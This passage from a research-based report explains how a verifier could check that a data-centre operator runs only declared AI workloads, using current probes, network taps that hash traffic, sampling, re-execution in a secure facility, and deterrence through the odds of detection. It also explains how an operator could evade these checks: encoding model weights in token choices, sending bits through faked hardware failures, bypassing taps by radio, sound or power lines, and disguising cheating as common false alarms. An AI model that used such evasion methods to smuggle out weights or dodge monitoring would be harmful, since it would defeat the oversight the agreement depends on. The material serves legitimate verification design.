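How much evidence a second alarm adds depends on whether the false alarms are independent. In this example, an alarm is 9.3 times as likely in an hour with hidden work as in an honest one. If two detectors raised false alarms independently, alarms from both would be $9.3^2 \approx 87$ times as likely with hidden work, and the probability of hidden work would rise from 0.9% after one alarm to 8% after both. But a software update might change the chip's signal and set off both detectors at once. If an honest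 chip that triggers the first detector has an 80% chance of triggering the second, the second alarm multiplies the odds by only $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and the probability rises from 0.9% to 1.2%. Successive alarms from one detector are not independent either, particularly when neighbouring windows share most of their data, as in Kimpson's monitor.

Shared causes also limit what the verifier can learn from the total number of alarms. In an honest fleet of 10,000 chips, about 1,074 would raise an alarm at some point in an hour. If the operator hid work on 1% of the chips, the expected number would rise to about 1,163. If false alarms were independent, their total would have a standard deviation of about 31, so the extra 89 would stand out. However, a rise in every chip's false-alarm rate from 10.7% to 11.6% would produce the same increase. Real rates can drift much more than that, as Kimpson's idle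 recordings did from one day to the next.

### Records that can settle an alarm

Evidence from a second source is more useful than more evidence from the first, because a software update or a faulty probe is unlikely to affect both in the same way. One such source is a *network tap*, which copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world.

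Each tap computes a hash of every group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the traffic. If the verifier later asks to check a group, the operator cannot substitute different data, because the hash would no longer match. An optical splitter, a glass component that sends the same light down two fibres, gives the operator a copy of the tap's output. The operator can then recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left the building. With this arrangement, neither side has to trust a chip that the other supplied.

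Cankaya's system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) builds on this design. It places taps around groups of as few as several hundred chips, which makes it easier to connect traffic with the chips that produced it. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add only around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, since the data might include medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for perhaps only a few days. Cankaya sees an advantage in keeping old records so that the verifier can re-examine them with better software, which early deletion would prevent.

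The verifier doesn't need to check all the traffic. If a fraction $p$ of requests break the rules and every check is reliable, checking $n$ random requests finds at least one violation with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects one request in a thousand, however large the fleet. It must choose the sample after receiving the hashes. Baker and colleagues warn that if the hashes determined which records to keep, an operator could keep making tiny changes to a record until its hash fell outside the sample.

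### From an alarm to a finding

Suppose a monitor's alarm for one chip lasts 40 seconds. The first steps in responding are common sense, and the rest follow the procedure in Cankaya's overview.

1. The verifier tests the probe, looks for alarms on other chips at the same time and asks the operator for an explanation.
2. If the explanation is inadequate, the verifier selects the hashes that arrived from the chip's group around those 40 seconds. It sends them into a secure facility inside the operator's data centre, over a link that carries data in one direction only.
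3. The operator supplies the matching traffic and a *manifest*, a list of the requests that the traffic contains. It also supplies the model and the details needed to reproduce the arithmetic exactly: the type of chip, the software versions, the division of work between chips and the size of each batch.
4. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have a computer in the facility. Each computer hashes the traffic and compares the results with the verifier's hashes.
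5. Each computer runs the declared requests again and compares the outputs with the recorded ones. It can pass the heavy arithmetic to a GPU that its owner does not trust, provided it withholds the recorded output, so that the GPU cannot simply copy the answer.
6. The computers compare their conclusions, and the facility releases a result only if they agree. If they found no problem, it releases nothing but the hashes they checked.

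If the traffic is missing or its hash does not match, the operator has failed the challenge. A difference between the recorded and recomputed outputs is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the work or its settings, or a fault may have changed the result. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation. This exposes an error in the facility's recomputation, but an error in the original run would produce the same mismatch every time. They cite studies that found between one and 30 memory errors per billion hours of operation. Because such errors are so rare, a second mismatch elsewhere in the sample would be much more suspicious.

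Matching outputs show that the declared requests were genuine, but they don't explain the alarm. The verifier could run the same batches on a similar chip and measure its current with a probe. If that chip's current also looks unusual, the reference recordings probably left out some declared work, such as long prompts. If it looks normal, the original chip may have been doing something else as well. This comparison would not be conclusive, because chips differ and the gap between declared and undeclared signals is narrow.

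Cankaya leaves the investigation of an unresolved case largely to politicians. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses, starting with requests for clarification through a permanent commission like those in arms control. The verifier could then take more samples from the suspect site. If doubts remained, the parties could let people inspect the declarations directly, first the operator's own employees and perhaps eventually the verifier, who would read the code. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

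### What traffic records and physical signals miss

Traffic records can miss work that stays inside the data centre. Cankaya and his co-authors say that their taps prevent the removal of hidden work's results but do not directly prevent the work itself. A hidden training run could use data already stored on site and not appear in the outside traffic until the operator tried to remove the finished model.

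The operator might smuggle a model out by hiding it in ordinary answers. When a verifier re-executes a request, small rounding differences may force it to accept more than one possible next token, and the operator can encode information in the choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and exactly reproducible inference would largely prevent such leaks.

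The result of a secret experiment can be small enough to leak through a faked hardware failure. An operator who tests eight training methods needs only three bits to report which one worked best, and could send them by cutting off an answer at a chosen word. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 failures a day among 200,000 GPUs, based on failure rates in Meta's training of Llama 3. Each could carry up to 13 bits, for a total of about 1,250 bits a day. That is too little to smuggle out a large model, but easily enough to report an experiment's result.

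A current probe or power meter can show that a chip was busy during hours declared idle, even if no data left the building, but not which model ran or what it produced. If an alarm had no matching traffic, the verifier would know that something probably ran but would have nothing to re-execute. Taps on the cables between chips might help, because hidden training across many chips requires them to exchange results. However, these cables carry far more data than the outside links, and the data consists of intermediate numbers that are hard to interpret without the operator's records. Cankaya's overview also includes memory challenges as an optional second check.

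### The secrecy conflict

A signal detailed enough to reveal hidden work can also reveal the operator's secrets. For example, if a probe on an H200 shows that the optimiser step lasts 23 milliseconds, and the operator uses Adam in 16-bit precision, the chip is updating at most about 8 billion weights. The timing of the other phases could reveal the batch size or how the operator divides a model between chips. Companies treat such details as trade secrets, and a rival state would have military reasons to want them.

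Researchers disagree about whether to measure or suppress these physical signals. Proposals such as Kimpson's measure them because they can expose hidden work that sends nothing through a tap. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) favours suppressing them. Taps work only if almost all communication passes through them, and an operator could bypass them using radio waves, sound or the power lines. Cankaya recommends filters on the power lines, and jammers and enclosures to block other routes. He thinks it is realistic to keep hidden communication below a few thousand bits a second, but not to eliminate it. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

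The two approaches can coexist if the verifier measures inside the shielded area and suppresses signals at its edge. The sensor's readings must then also stay inside or leave through a controlled exit. In Cankaya's overview, sensors that watch for stray radio or sound send the verifier only an alarm. A current probe could do the same, but an inspector could not tell from the alarm alone what caused it. One compromise would be to treat the recording like network traffic. The probe would send out a hash, the operator would store the recording, and the secure facility would analyse it only after an alarm.

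Even a yes-or-no result reveals some information. Baker and colleagues would start with a single bit and release more only if an investigation required it. They warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm or some training data. A dishonest verifier could also leak information by deliberately making its computer disagree with the others, because the absence of a result is itself a signal. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many such failures they will tolerate.

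Ownership of the sensors creates a similar conflict. An operator could falsify readings from its own sensor, and a verifier could use its sensor to spy on the operator. Cankaya proposes that the verifier install the sensors and that both sides inspect them at random. For digital equipment, where inspection might miss a hidden flaw, each side would rely only on its own devices and monitor what the other side's devices send.

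All of this depends on people guarding the equipment. Cankaya does not expect seals or tamper-proof chips to stop a capable state on their own. He wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the sensor cables and everyone who enters, using cameras and possibly guards from several countries or backgrounds who watch each other. The secure facility needs the strictest protection because the verifier's computers there handle the operator's models and customer data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. It might occupy only three racks, so guarding it closely is more practical than guarding a whole data centre that way.

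### Deterrence and the excuse of a fault

A verification system does not have to catch every violation. Cankaya borrows the idea of a *covert adversary* from cryptography, meaning a party that will cheat only if it expects to remain undetected. If $q$ is the probability of detection, $L$ the loss from being caught and $G$ the gain from cheating, deterrence requires

$$qL > G.$$

If the penalty for being caught is 20 times what the operator hopes to gain, a detection probability just above 5% is enough to deter cheating. Repeated cheating also raises the risk. An operator who faces a 5% chance of detection each day has a 95% chance of being caught within about two months, if each day's chance is independent. The days may not be independent, because the operator can rehearse on a copy of the monitoring system and use a method that works every time. Cankaya replies that the method would have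 to defeat every layer of monitoring at once.

The stronger objection is that detection does not prove intent. An operator whose records do not match can blame a software bug or a failed chip. If $a$ is the probability that the parties accept a detected violation as deliberate, the condition becomes $qaL > G$. If an operator can explain away nine detections in ten, $a$ is 0.1, and the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 5% to 50%. Frequent false alarms make excuses more believable, and an operator might make its cheating resemble a common false alarm so that inspectors learn to ignore it.

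Treating every discrepancy as a violation would lead to false accusations, which Cankaya expects would quickly destroy an agreement. He cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. He proposes extensive testing before deployment to learn which faults occur and why, followed by an agreed procedure that attributes every anomaly to error or malice. He does not say how to design this procedure, and asks weapons verification experts for suggestions.

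Counting failures over many days can make some excuses less believable. Suppose a site normally has 96 failures a day and the operator fakes another ten. One day's total would not look unusual, because chance alone causes a standard deviation of about 10. Over 30 days, the operator would add 300 failures to an expected 2,880, which is more than five standard deviations above normal. But the verifier has to know the normal rate, and if the operator had faked ten failures a day from the start, that rate would already include them. A single batch of bad chips could also cause many genuine failures.

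Baker and colleagues suggest imposing a partial penalty for an ambiguous finding, or a full penalty with some probability, so that an operator cannot commit a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. Honest operators would sometimes be penalised too, which would give them a reason to maintain their equipment well but also a reason not to join the agreement.

Deterrence also requires investigators to reach a finding in time. An operator with 100,000 lightly used H100s could in theory do 10²⁶ hidden operations in about 15 days. If the investigation takes a month, the operator could have a finished model before anyone establishes that it cheated. Switching off the chips during the investigation would prevent this, but it would be very expensive for the operator, who would be innocent in 99 out of 100 alarms in the earlier example.
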